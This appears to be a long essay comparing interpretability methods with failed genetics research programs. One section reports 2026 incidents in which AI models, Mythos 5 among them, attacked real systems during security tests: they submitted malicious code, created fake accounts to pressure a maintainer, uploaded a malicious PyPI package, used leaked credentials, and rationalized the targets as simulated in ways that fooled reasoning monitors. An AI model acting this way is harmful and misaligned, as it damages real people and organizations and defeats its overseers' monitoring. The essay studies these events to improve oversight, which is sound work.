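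The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers' AI agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. The agent found the cause by editing the prompt and rerunning the model, which typically cost one or two dollars per behavior.

Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such edits and used them to test predictions. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers had already run each edit and measured its effect. They counted a claim as true if the rate had moved by at least 50 points and false if it had moved by at most 15, and left out the unclear cases in between.

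In some conditions the predictor could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The researchers scored the predictor by how often it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tried, and every change was small enough to be due to chance.

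The result also held for a second target model and for predictors from OpenAI and Google, so a weak agent is less likely to explain it. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success. All four researchers had helped build at least one of the tools tested, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

The predictor sometimes changed its answer because of information from the tools, but the good and bad changes roughly canceled out. The tools' output typically mentioned both the concept in the prompt and the behavior without connecting them. Among claims where the edit changed the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases.

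This helps explain why the same tools do better in auditing games. Suppose researchers train a model to keep a certain word secret. An investigator can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation, and that concept will often be the secret. This method doesn't help with Gemma's mistake, because its cause, the word "max", is already in the prompt.

The test puts internal tools at a disadvantage in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviors whose causes could be revealed by editing the prompt, which are the cases where researchers need internal tools least. They also had to exclude steering, since a predictor that can change the model's activations comes close to running the experiment. A developer who wants to know whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a model's choice may have no prompt edit that isolates that suspicion. The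 researchers say that failure on their test is a bad sign for internal tools in these harder cases, but doesn't settle whether the tools would fail there too.

Defenders of these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can then check in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behavior. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The researchers described each behavior to two older Claude models, without mentioning the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten.

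Four cases are too few to conclude that internal tools never suggest anything new. The guessers also had a large advantage, because someone had already noticed the behavior and described it to them. AuditBench's agent had no such description, and without a tool it missed the bias against regulation in 15 of 16 attempts. Internal tools may therefore be more useful for noticing a problem than for explaining one that researchers can already describe.

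### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI models attacked real people and systems during security tests, which gave investigators important behaviors to study that nobody had planted. On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. The models had internet access and were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

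AISI's researchers studied the incident from outside, by recreating it in a simulation and questioning the models about it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also gave bad reasons for treating its targets as simulated. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more invalid justifications than any other model they compared, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was not real.

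Replays alone had therefore revealed a gap between what the model did and what it acknowledged, but they couldn't show directly whether it had doubts that it left out of its reasoning. Anthropic looked for such doubts in three other incidents, using both replays and tools for examining the model's internals on the same transcripts.

In September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of those incidents, one of which also involved Mythos 5. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation. In July Anthropic had concluded that its models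 attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but by September it thought their reasoning had been biased.

Most of the evidence for this came from outside the model. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original actions one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified such evidence only three times, or about 1% of the time.

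Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model was about to settle on the PyPI plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. When a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded by the original route, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do it.

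In another experiment, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It seems to have continued partly because it had already started.

The internal evidence was much weaker. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning called the environment a simulation. For 44 of them, or 19%, the natural language autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. A second tool measured how closely the model's activations resembled those that normally come before a given word. Activity linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" was elevated at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

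Both results fit the idea that the model had doubts it didn't express. But the difference in the second result is small, and the 19% would be stronger evidence with a similar control, since these autoencoders sometimes produce false information. Anthropic called the internal results inconclusive on their own.

Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalization in the models' answers to questions. In another of the incidents, an internal research model had broken into unrelated companies' systems. In 210 answers, it agreed that it shouldn't attack real targets but then carried on. Using the autoencoder, Anthropic found a stable sign of rationalization in ten of these. It found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped, but there may have been only about 15 such answers. If there were 15, a signal that appears in ten of 210 answers would be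 missing from all 15 about half the time by chance.

In these incidents, internal tools supported an explanation that investigators had already reached by replaying and questioning the models. Three incidents are far too few to rank the methods in general, and the explanation can't be checked against a known cause because nobody planted the behavior. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them, and is less sure of both replays and internal tools.

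People also found the incidents without looking inside a model. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of its four incidents. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Including AISI's, all five incidents were found from text or network activity. None of these searches used activations, so the count doesn't show what an internal search would have found.

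One of Anthropic's tests points to a use for internal evidence. The company ran its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, on the old transcripts and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had argued that everything was simulated, and its argument led the monitors to the same conclusion. A detector that read activations would not have to rely on that argument, but its usefulness would depend on how often the same signal appears in harmless runs.

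Newer models present a similar problem. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at recognizing a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation accounts for the improvement they saw after the AISI incident. Another simulated replay can't easily settle this, because the model may recognize that test too. Researchers could try steering the model, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, but the same doubt about side effects would apply.

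## Research programs in genetics that failed or misled

AI researchers may not learn for years which of their findings about models are mistakes, but geneticists have had time to find some of theirs. Several large research programs in genetics ran for a decade or more before better evidence showed that their results were wrong, or right but much less useful than people had hoped. Some started from a gene and others from a trait.

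### Candidate genes for depression

Twin studies attribute about 37% of the variation in people's risk of depression to genetic differences. In the 1990s researchers couldn't afford to test the whole genome, so they picked "candidate" genes that seemed likely to matter and compared common variants of them in people with and without depression. The favorite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells and that many antidepressants block. Part of this gene comes in a short and a long version, which laboratories could easily tell apart.

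Early studies linking particular genes to depression reported promising results, and when later studies contradicted them, many researchers made the hypothesis more complicated. In the early 2000s, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version of the serotonin transporter gene. By 2018, other papers had cited theirs more than 8,000 times. Other researchers suspected that the earlier studies had chosen the right genes but the wrong variants. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes by 2013, and few groups agreed. Pooled analyses of the published studies covered 26 genes and gave a statistically significant result for seven.

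An early warning came in 2002, when *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues) found that only six of 166 reported variant-disease associations, each studied at least three times, had replicated consistently. Well over half of the other 160 had replicated at least once, so a single successful replication was weak evidence for an association.

In 2019 researchers reported a test of the 18 genes that depression studies had examined most often. They registered their main analyses in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They tried eight measures of depression and looked for interactions between the genes and childhood abuse, adult trauma and poverty. No interaction passed their significance threshold. One variant had a tiny effect on current symptoms, but they ran about 120 such tests. If the tests were independent, chance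 would produce a result that strong about a fifth of the time. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. The 18 included five of the seven genes that the pooled analyses had supported.

In the same data, childhood abuse raised the odds of depression by about 66%, so the measurements were good enough to reveal a known cause. This weakens a common objection from defenders of candidate genes, that large studies measure depression too crudely. Simulations also showed that the samples would have revealed effects large enough for small studies to detect, even if half of the diagnoses had been made by coin toss.

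The small studies had little chance of detecting real effects. In a 2018 genome-wide study of about 480,000 people, the variant with the strongest evidence changed the odds of depression by only 4.4%. A study needs about 34,100 people to detect such an effect 80% of the time at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. A review of 103 studies of interactions between candidate genes and the environment found a median sample of 345 people. At that threshold, a study of this size would detect the variant about 6% of the time, and it would report an effect for a variant that does nothing 5% of the time. Yet 96% of the first reports in the review were positive, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate them. Researchers and journals had presumably left many negative results unpublished, which would have misled anyone who pooled the published ones.

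Starting from a gene was only partly to blame, since a study of one gene in 100,000 people would have correctly shown that the gene hardly mattered. The biological story behind each gene also made weak evidence look better than it was, and gave researchers a reason to keep searching for circumstances in which the gene would have an effect. The program lasted more than 25 years. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) included studies from as late as 2019.

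### Knockouts that showed nothing

When geneticists disable a gene and see no change, they may wrongly conclude that it does very little. The gene may matter only under conditions nobody has tested, as the yeast surveys showed for many genes, or another gene may compensate for its loss. *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* (2015), an essay on the limits of explaining cells by simple circuits, describes a case of such compensation in worms. The gene *elt-2* seemed to be the master switch for building a gut, but worms without it still developed a reasonable approximation of one. When researchers also removed the related gene *elt-7*, the gut was far more defective, though some normal gut cells remained among the damaged ones. Disabling genes in pairs can reveal such backups, but a full search of 20,000 genes would require testing about 200 million pairs.

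Zebrafish researchers ran into a stranger problem with morpholinos, the synthetic strands that bind to messenger RNA and were their main tool for blocking genes from the early 2000s. *Genome-Wide Reverse Genetics Framework to Identify Novel Functions of the Vertebrate Secretome* reported visible defects for 18 of the first 150 genes in one morpholino survey. The researchers sensibly kept doses low and excluded effects that came with known signs of general damage. They also confirmed 15 of 16 effects with a second morpholino that bound to a different part of the same RNA.

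New gene-editing tools then made it easy to disable the genes themselves. For *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes* (2015), Kok, Shin and colleagues mutated more than 20 genes and found that only a few of the mutations harmed the embryo. Mutants for ten of the genes lacked the defects that earlier researchers had seen with morpholinos. The team also checked other published morpholino effects against a large collection of mutants, and about 80% of the effects did not appear in the mutants. They concluded that mutants should become the standard for deciding what a zebrafish gene does.

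Many of the missing effects were probably side effects of the morpholinos. A morpholino can bind to the wrong RNA or activate *p53*, a gene that causes cells to die, and the damage can look like a defect in development. Two morpholinos can share a general side effect such as *p53* activation, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than it seemed.

In at least one case, though, the mutant misled researchers. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues studied *egfl7*, a gene involved in forming blood vessels, in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (2015). Fish that received the morpholino had severe vessel defects, but the mutants grew into fertile adults, and fewer than 5% had even a small brain hemorrhage.

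The team injected the morpholino into a mixed group of embryos, about a quarter of which were mutants. If a side effect caused the damage, mutants should have suffered as often as the others, making up about eight of the 32 embryos with damaged vessels. Only three were mutants. At half the dose, one of the 42 embryos with damaged vessels was a mutant. The morpholino was therefore doing most of its harm by blocking *egfl7*, and the mutants had almost no working *egfl7* to block. The mutants also made more of several related proteins called emilins, one of them at more than five times the normal level. Fish that received the morpholino did not make more emilins, but many developed normal circulation when the team gave them extra emilin RNA. The mutants had apparently compensated for the missing gene.

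*Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* (El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2019) traced this compensation to the destruction of faulty RNA. Many mutations put a stop signal too early in the RNA, and cells destroy RNA with this error. This destruction somehow makes genes with similar sequences more active. When the team disabled part of the machinery that destroys faulty RNA, the compensation stopped, and when they injected unstable RNA into normal embryos, it started. The missing protein was not the trigger, since compensation continued when the team supplied mutants with normal RNA for the broken gene.

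This suggested a better way to make a knockout: delete the whole gene, or the stretch of DNA that switches it on, so that the cell makes no RNA to destroy. Most of the mutants the team made this way did not compensate. The *egfl7* mutants made this way compensated less and had obvious vessel defects.

Researchers still disagree about what triggers this response. In *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* (2025), Xie, Jakutis and colleagues cut a gene's RNA in mouse cells without mutating the gene. A related gene became more active even though the amount of the first gene's protein had not noticeably fallen, which supports the view that the destruction of RNA triggers the response. A rival group thinks a protein called Upf3a starts it by binding to the faulty RNA while the RNA is still whole. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective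 mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (2026) has since identified another protein, ILF3, that connects the destruction of RNA to the related genes.

Compensation probably explains only part of the 80%. In *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish* (2017), Stainier, Raz and colleagues give three other reasons why a morpholino can have a stronger effect than a mutation. The morpholino may have side effects, or the mutation may leave the gene partly working. The mother's RNA may also protect a mutant embryo, as it does in flies, but a morpholino can block that RNA too.

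The direction of research matters more here than it did for depression. If an animal in a forward screen compensates for a mutation, researchers miss the gene, but they don't publish a false claim that it is unimportant. Researchers who start with the gene have to interpret the absence of an effect, and for years they couldn't distinguish a gene that does nothing from one whose loss the animal had compensated for. But the false effects of morpholinos were a fault of the reagent, and a reverse geneticist with better tools could have avoided them.

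### Ten years from chromosome to gene

Researchers who start from a trait don't have to guess which gene matters, but they can spend years finding it. Huntington's disease is an inherited disease that destroys nerve cells. In 1983, researchers studying large families, including one in Venezuela, found a marker on chromosome 4 that relatives inherited together with the disease. They didn't find the gene until 1993.

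Researchers narrowed the search for the disease gene by looking for crossovers, the swaps of segments between chromosomes that happen when the body makes eggs and sperm. Because of these swaps, a relative occasionally inherits the disease without a nearby marker, which shows which side of the marker the gene is on. Such cases are rare when the marker is close to the gene. Two places a million DNA letters apart are separated in only about one birth in 100, and a stretch that long can contain dozens of genes. Some families also gave contradictory results, and researchers spent several years searching the wrong place, the tip of the chromosome. The gene they eventually found contains a three-letter sequence, CAG, that repeats too many times in people with the disease.

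The researchers were right from the start that a single gene was responsible. The search took ten years mainly because they first had to map the genes in the region. With a sequenced genome, it would take far less time.

No treatment has yet been approved to slow the disease. The closest is uniQure's AMT-130, a gene therapy that surgeons deliver into the brain to reduce production of the harmful protein. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* reported in September 2026 that people who received the high dose still showed signs of slower decline, but called the comparison with untreated patients complicated. The US Food and Drug Administration has accepted uniQure's application and aims to decide by May 1, 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. Approval on that date would come 44 years after researchers found the marker and 34 years after they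 found the gene. Starting from the trait can't explain the 34-year delay, because researchers have known which gene to target since 1993.

### Traits with too many causes

Family studies worked for Huntington's because one gene causes the disease and doctors can usually tell who has it. Psychiatric geneticists tried the same method on illnesses without these advantages. In 1987 one group linked bipolar disorder in an Amish family to chromosome 11, and in 1988 another linked schizophrenia in British and Icelandic families to chromosome 5. Neither result held up. The evidence for the Amish link disappeared within two years, after the researchers studied more relatives and two people they had counted as healthy became ill.

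The usual measure of evidence in these studies, the LOD score, shows why two people could matter so much. It is the base-10 logarithm of how much better the family data fit a link between marker and disease than no link. Suppose researchers can tell for each of ten children whether the marker and the disease status traveled together. If the marker sits right beside the gene, all ten should match. If it has nothing to do with the gene, each child matches with probability 1/2, and the chance of ten matches is 1 in 1,024. Ten matches therefore give

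LOD = log₁₀(1/0.5¹⁰) ≈ 3.0

which is the traditional threshold for claiming a link. Now suppose one of the children has become ill for an unrelated reason and doesn't match. The best explanation that still includes a link is a crossover rate of 1 in 10, which gives

LOD = log₁₀(0.1 × 0.9⁹/0.5¹⁰) ≈ 1.6

One exception has reduced the odds in favor of a link from about 1,000 to 1 to about 40 to 1.

Schizophrenia produces many such exceptions, because different people develop it for different reasons and its boundaries with other illnesses are unclear. Researchers could also count milder illnesses as cases or leave them out, and each extra definition they tried made it more likely that the score would exceed 3 by chance. They continued these studies into the 2000s without finding a gene that explained a large share of cases.

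The trait-first approach was more clearly at fault here than with Huntington's. It depends on the trait having few causes, but a psychiatric diagnosis names a group of symptoms, which may have many. Starting from genes didn't help either. The favorite candidate genes for schizophrenia did no better in large samples than the ones for depression.

### Thousands of tiny effects

In the 2000s, cheap chips that read hundreds of thousands of variants at once gave researchers another way to start from the trait. In a genome-wide association study, they compare people with and without a disease at every measured variant, so they don't need to choose genes in advance or find large families. These studies have replicated far better than candidate-gene studies, but they have not produced the short lists of genes that many people expected. By 2022 researchers had linked schizophrenia to 287 regions of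 the genome. They had also linked height to about 12,000 variants, using data from more than five million people. Most of these variants have very small effects.

In 2017, Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the "omnigenic" model to explain why variants affecting a trait such as height are spread over most of the genome. These variants tend to lie in DNA that is active in the relevant kinds of cell, but genes with an obvious connection to the trait are only slightly overrepresented. In their model, a modest number of "core" genes affect the trait directly. Almost every other gene active in the relevant cells affects it a little, because genes regulate one another through densely connected networks and some of this influence reaches the core genes. These peripheral genes are so numerous that together they account for most of the inherited variation.

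An electronics experiment makes such diffuse influence easier to believe. *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* describes how Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution in the 1990s to program a chip to tell two tones apart. After about 4,100 generations, the chip worked very well, using at most 100 elements. Thompson then fixed the output of every element the chip could do without. Five of the elements it still needed had no visible connection to the rest of the circuit, and one of these had a large effect. No engineer would have designed the chip that way, but the evolutionary process did not favor designs that people could understand.

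Naomi Wray and colleagues replied in 2018 that the omnigenic model was still too simple. They agreed that common diseases have a great many genetic causes, but doubted that each disease has a small set of core genes. Bodies have many backup mechanisms, so two patients with the same diagnosis may have different combinations of failures. They thought researchers should not design experiments around finding core genes, and should put more effort into grouping similar patients.

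Wray and colleagues' argument seems stronger for broad diagnoses such as schizophrenia. Unless researchers can identify core genes independently, "core" may just mean the genes whose role they already understand. The omnigenic model is more plausible for a trait like blood cholesterol, where biochemists know many of the genes that act on it directly.

In either case, the expectation that a common disease would have a handful of important genes was wrong. If a trait has thousands of causes, researchers can't get a short and complete list of them, whether they start from the trait or from the genes. The association studies themselves didn't give wrong answers, and a few of their findings have led to treatments.

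### The controls geneticists adopted

The simplest remedy for false associations was a stricter significance threshold. A genome-wide study is equivalent to about a million independent tests, so a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false positives if no variant had any effect. Geneticists divide 0.05 by a million and accept only results with *p* < 5 × 10⁻⁸. At this threshold, a study needs about five times as many people to detect the same effect equally often, or roughly 170,000 instead of 34,100 for the depression variant. Geneticists also check results in people who were not in the first study.

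Even real effects can fail to replicate if the second sample is too small. The researchers who tested the 18 candidate genes also tested 16 of the strongest variants from a genome-wide study of depression in about 115,000 other people. Three replicated. Given the tiny effects and the size of the sample, the researchers calculated that between two and seven should. A failure to replicate therefore means little until someone has calculated how likely a real effect was to replicate.

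In animal experiments, geneticists look for several independent mutations in the same gene. A chemical that damages one gene usually damages others in the same animal, and any of them could cause the trait being studied. If each mutant has 20 damaged genes out of 20,000, two unrelated mutants will share a damaged gene by chance only about 2% of the time (20 × 20/20,000). A damaged gene shared by two animals with the same unusual trait is therefore a strong candidate for the cause.

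This control works less well when the mutants look normal. *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes three independent mutations in the worm gene *unc-89*, none of which has an obvious effect. All three reduce the amount of RNA from the gene, and a related gene is more active in all three mutants. When researchers deleted a large part of *unc-89*, including part of the DNA that switches it on, the worms grew poorly and had fertility problems. The three normal-looking mutants therefore did not show that the worm can do without the gene. Independent mutations should also be of different kinds, or they may all lead to the same wrong conclusion.

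Another control, called a rescue, is to restore the gene and see whether the trait goes away. If mutant fish develop normally after researchers give them a working copy, the missing gene was probably the cause. This is good evidence, but it has misled careful researchers. Law and Sargent (2014), in *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, reported that fish without the gene *pak4* were normal and fertile. Their earlier morpholino experiments had indicated that the gene was important, and a rescue had supported that conclusion. They now believed that the earlier effect had been false. However, another gene may have compensated for the loss of *pak4*, as Rossi and colleagues found in *egfl7* mutants a year later. In the *egfl7* experiments, emilin RNA also rescued the fish, even though the morpholino had blocked a different gene. A successful rescue therefore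 shows that adding a gene is enough to repair the damage, but not that losing that gene caused it.

The most decisive check on a morpholino is to inject it into mutants that completely lack the gene's function, as Stainier and colleagues recommend. It has no gene function to block in these fish, so any defects beyond those the mutants already have must be side effects. If the morpholino harms normal fish but not the mutants, the harm probably comes from blocking the gene, and the mutants may be compensating for its loss. *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes* (Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for cases where a mutant is hard to interpret. The researchers alter only the DNA for the morpholino's binding site, in a part of the gene that doesn't encode protein, so the gene should keep working. If the morpholino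 still harms these fish, the harm doesn't come from blocking the gene.

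## The matching errors in interpretability, and the controls that catch them

Interpretability researchers have found some of their errors faster than geneticists found theirs, partly because they can alter a network and rerun it within minutes. Several of these errors resemble the ones in genetics. Researchers found most of them by making a comparison that earlier work had left out, such as running the same method on an untrained network.

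### Explanations that fit an untrained network

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested such maps by replacing the weights of a trained image-recognition network with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any trained network.

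Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers, treat the result as a failure of saliency maps in general, which overstates the evidence. The test's outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks on which Guided Backprop does as well as plain gradients.

Saliency maps start from a decision, so they aren't strictly component-first, but component-first researchers have made the same mistake of trusting an explanation because it looks sensible. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most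 to dated events, and among sentences from novels, to people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Two annotators looked at lists of the ten sentences that most strongly activated each BERT neuron, and agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of them. They also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the lists for randomly chosen directions in BERT's activation space, but in only 14% of lists of random sentences. Similar sentences lie close together in that space, so the top ten along almost any direction tend to have something in common. A clear pattern in a neuron's list was therefore poor evidence that the neuron represented anything.

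Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, an AI could describe the features from both about equally well. Most words in text are rare, and random weights may preserve enough of this structure for an SAE to find a feature that is active whenever a certain word appears.

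Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that the usual scores didn't capture, and they don't conclude that SAEs fail. In the later layers of the trained models, but not the random ones, features responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests that the features were more abstract.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four kinds of SAE each reproduced 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. They also trained SAEs on a real model while forcing every direction to stay near a random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because each direction could still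 turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for a good deal of learning.

### Self-repair

Ablation can mislead researchers in much the same way as a gene knockout that shows no effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model one at a time. After they removed a middle layer, later layers compensated, restoring about 70% of the lost effect on the model's answer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found this self-repair in several model families, even after removing a single attention head. The repair was partial and varied widely between prompts. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalization, which rescales a model's activity and so amplifies whatever remains after a removal.

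The circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John shows how large the error can be. In GPT-2 small, three heads are largely responsible for producing the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally scores the correct name 2.57 points above the wrong one, and that removing all three heads reduces this margin by only 0.28. Eight other heads act as backups, so someone who ablated only the first three would wrongly conclude that they hardly matter. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

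Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring how much each head matters before and after they remove the main ones. Heads whose importance grows are suspected backups. They then remove the main heads again while holding the suspected backups at their original outputs. The margin falls sharply, so the change in those heads had been preserving the answer.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation. Suppose an early part of a model adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later part always subtracts 40% of whatever the early part adds. Together they add 3. If researchers remove the early part, the later part subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 3. Anyone who expected a fall of 5 might wrongly conclude that another part had compensated for the other 2.

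To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true or false, and varied the strength *λ* of an important early signal instead of deleting it. At *λ* = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it favors neither answer, and at −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite statement. They found that a later part's contribution *E* to the correct answer roughly follows a straight line:

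*E* = *own* + *γλ*

Here *own* is what the part contributes when the signal is neutral, and *γ* is how strongly it responds to the signal. A part with a negative *γ* is a "counterweight", like the later part in the example. Of 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. The team had selected parts connected with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere in a model.

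Ablation understates how much the removed part normally contributes if the model has a true backup for it. If the other part is a counterweight, ablation correctly measures what the model loses, and the error is to expect a bigger loss. The two teams disagree about which kind dominates in the GPT-2 circuit, where Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights. Gong and colleagues' test can't settle the disagreement, because holding a counterweight at its original negative output would also reduce the margin.

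### Probes that learn the wrong property

Behavior-first researchers are more likely to go wrong when they choose their examples. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in the usual way to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, using benchmark questions and messages from real users. The probe looked nearly perfect, but it had learned to recognize the format. When she had an AI rewrite the users' messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests.

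Devbunova then trained a probe on test and ordinary prompts in both formats, so that format no longer predicted the label. This probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages. Part of this improvement may be spurious, because her informal "test" prompts all came from one collection of dialogues, which the new probe could have learned to recognize. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) raises a similar doubt about published results, reporting that a direction designed to carry no information about testing still achieves much of the published scores.

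Lie detectors have the same weakness. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception on examples in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one set, the model is instructed to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer appears in the wrong kind of brackets and an incorrect answer in the right kind, so a probe that has learned to detect whether instructions were followed will rate the incorrect answer as more truthful. In another set, the false answer is the more likely continuation of the text. In the third, the model is playing a character who privately believes the false answer. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests. The team's new probe passed them all, but the team also designed the tests, so others should try it on new ones.

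### Steering that fails, reverses or disrupts

Researchers usually report the average effect of steering, which can hide inputs on which steering fails or does the opposite of what they intended. In AuditBench, for example, honesty steering produced false confessions.

Ahmad and colleagues' measurements suggest one way an effect can reverse. In a Gemma model, they replaced a late neuron's activity with its activity on the opposite statement. This made the correct answer more likely, because the neuron normally suppresses that answer. After they distorted the early signal strongly enough, the same kind of replacement made the correct answer less likely. A steering direction that acts through such neurons could help on one input and hurt on another, depending on what else is active.

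An intervention can also change behavior just by disturbing the network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues give an example from neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026). When researchers suddenly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits, so its effect was poor evidence of what the region did.

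Rushing and Nanda found a comparable effect in a small language model. Setting one head's output to zero sometimes raised the score of the correct next word, even though the head had been supporting that word. The head was in the last layer, so no later layer could have responded, and the rise came from normalization. Geneticists can choose the dose of a morpholino, but Ahmad and colleagues note that setting a component to zero can push its activity well outside its natural range, by an amount that differs between prompts.

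Four of these errors have a reasonably close counterpart in genetics:

| Interpretability | Genetics | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Self-repair after ablation | Compensation after a knockout | Mutant fish make more of related proteins, while a counterweight only stops opposing the missing part |
| Hand-picked features with a plausible meaning | Candidate genes with a plausible role | Geneticists had a story before they saw the data, while interpretability researchers often invent one afterward |
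| Probes that learn a correlate | Markers inherited along with a disease | A marker lies near the gene and helps researchers find it, while a correlate such as format may lead nowhere |
| Disruptive steering | Side effects of morpholinos | A morpholino has one intended target, while researchers may not know what a steering direction should affect |

Self-repair is the loosest of these parallels with genetics. A fish embryo has days to change which genes are active, whereas a network's weights stay fixed and its later layers respond within a single forward pass. Hand-picked features also need a different remedy from candidate genes. Larger samples exposed the false genes, but testing more Quora questions would only have reinforced the impression that neuron 221 was about songs.

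### Four controls for a "deception direction"

Hu and colleagues propose a general rule of asking what each kind of evidence can establish. Neither a successful probe nor a successful intervention shows what a component does. To show that, researchers have to state what operation they think the component performs, then predict what should change when they alter the component and what should stay the same.

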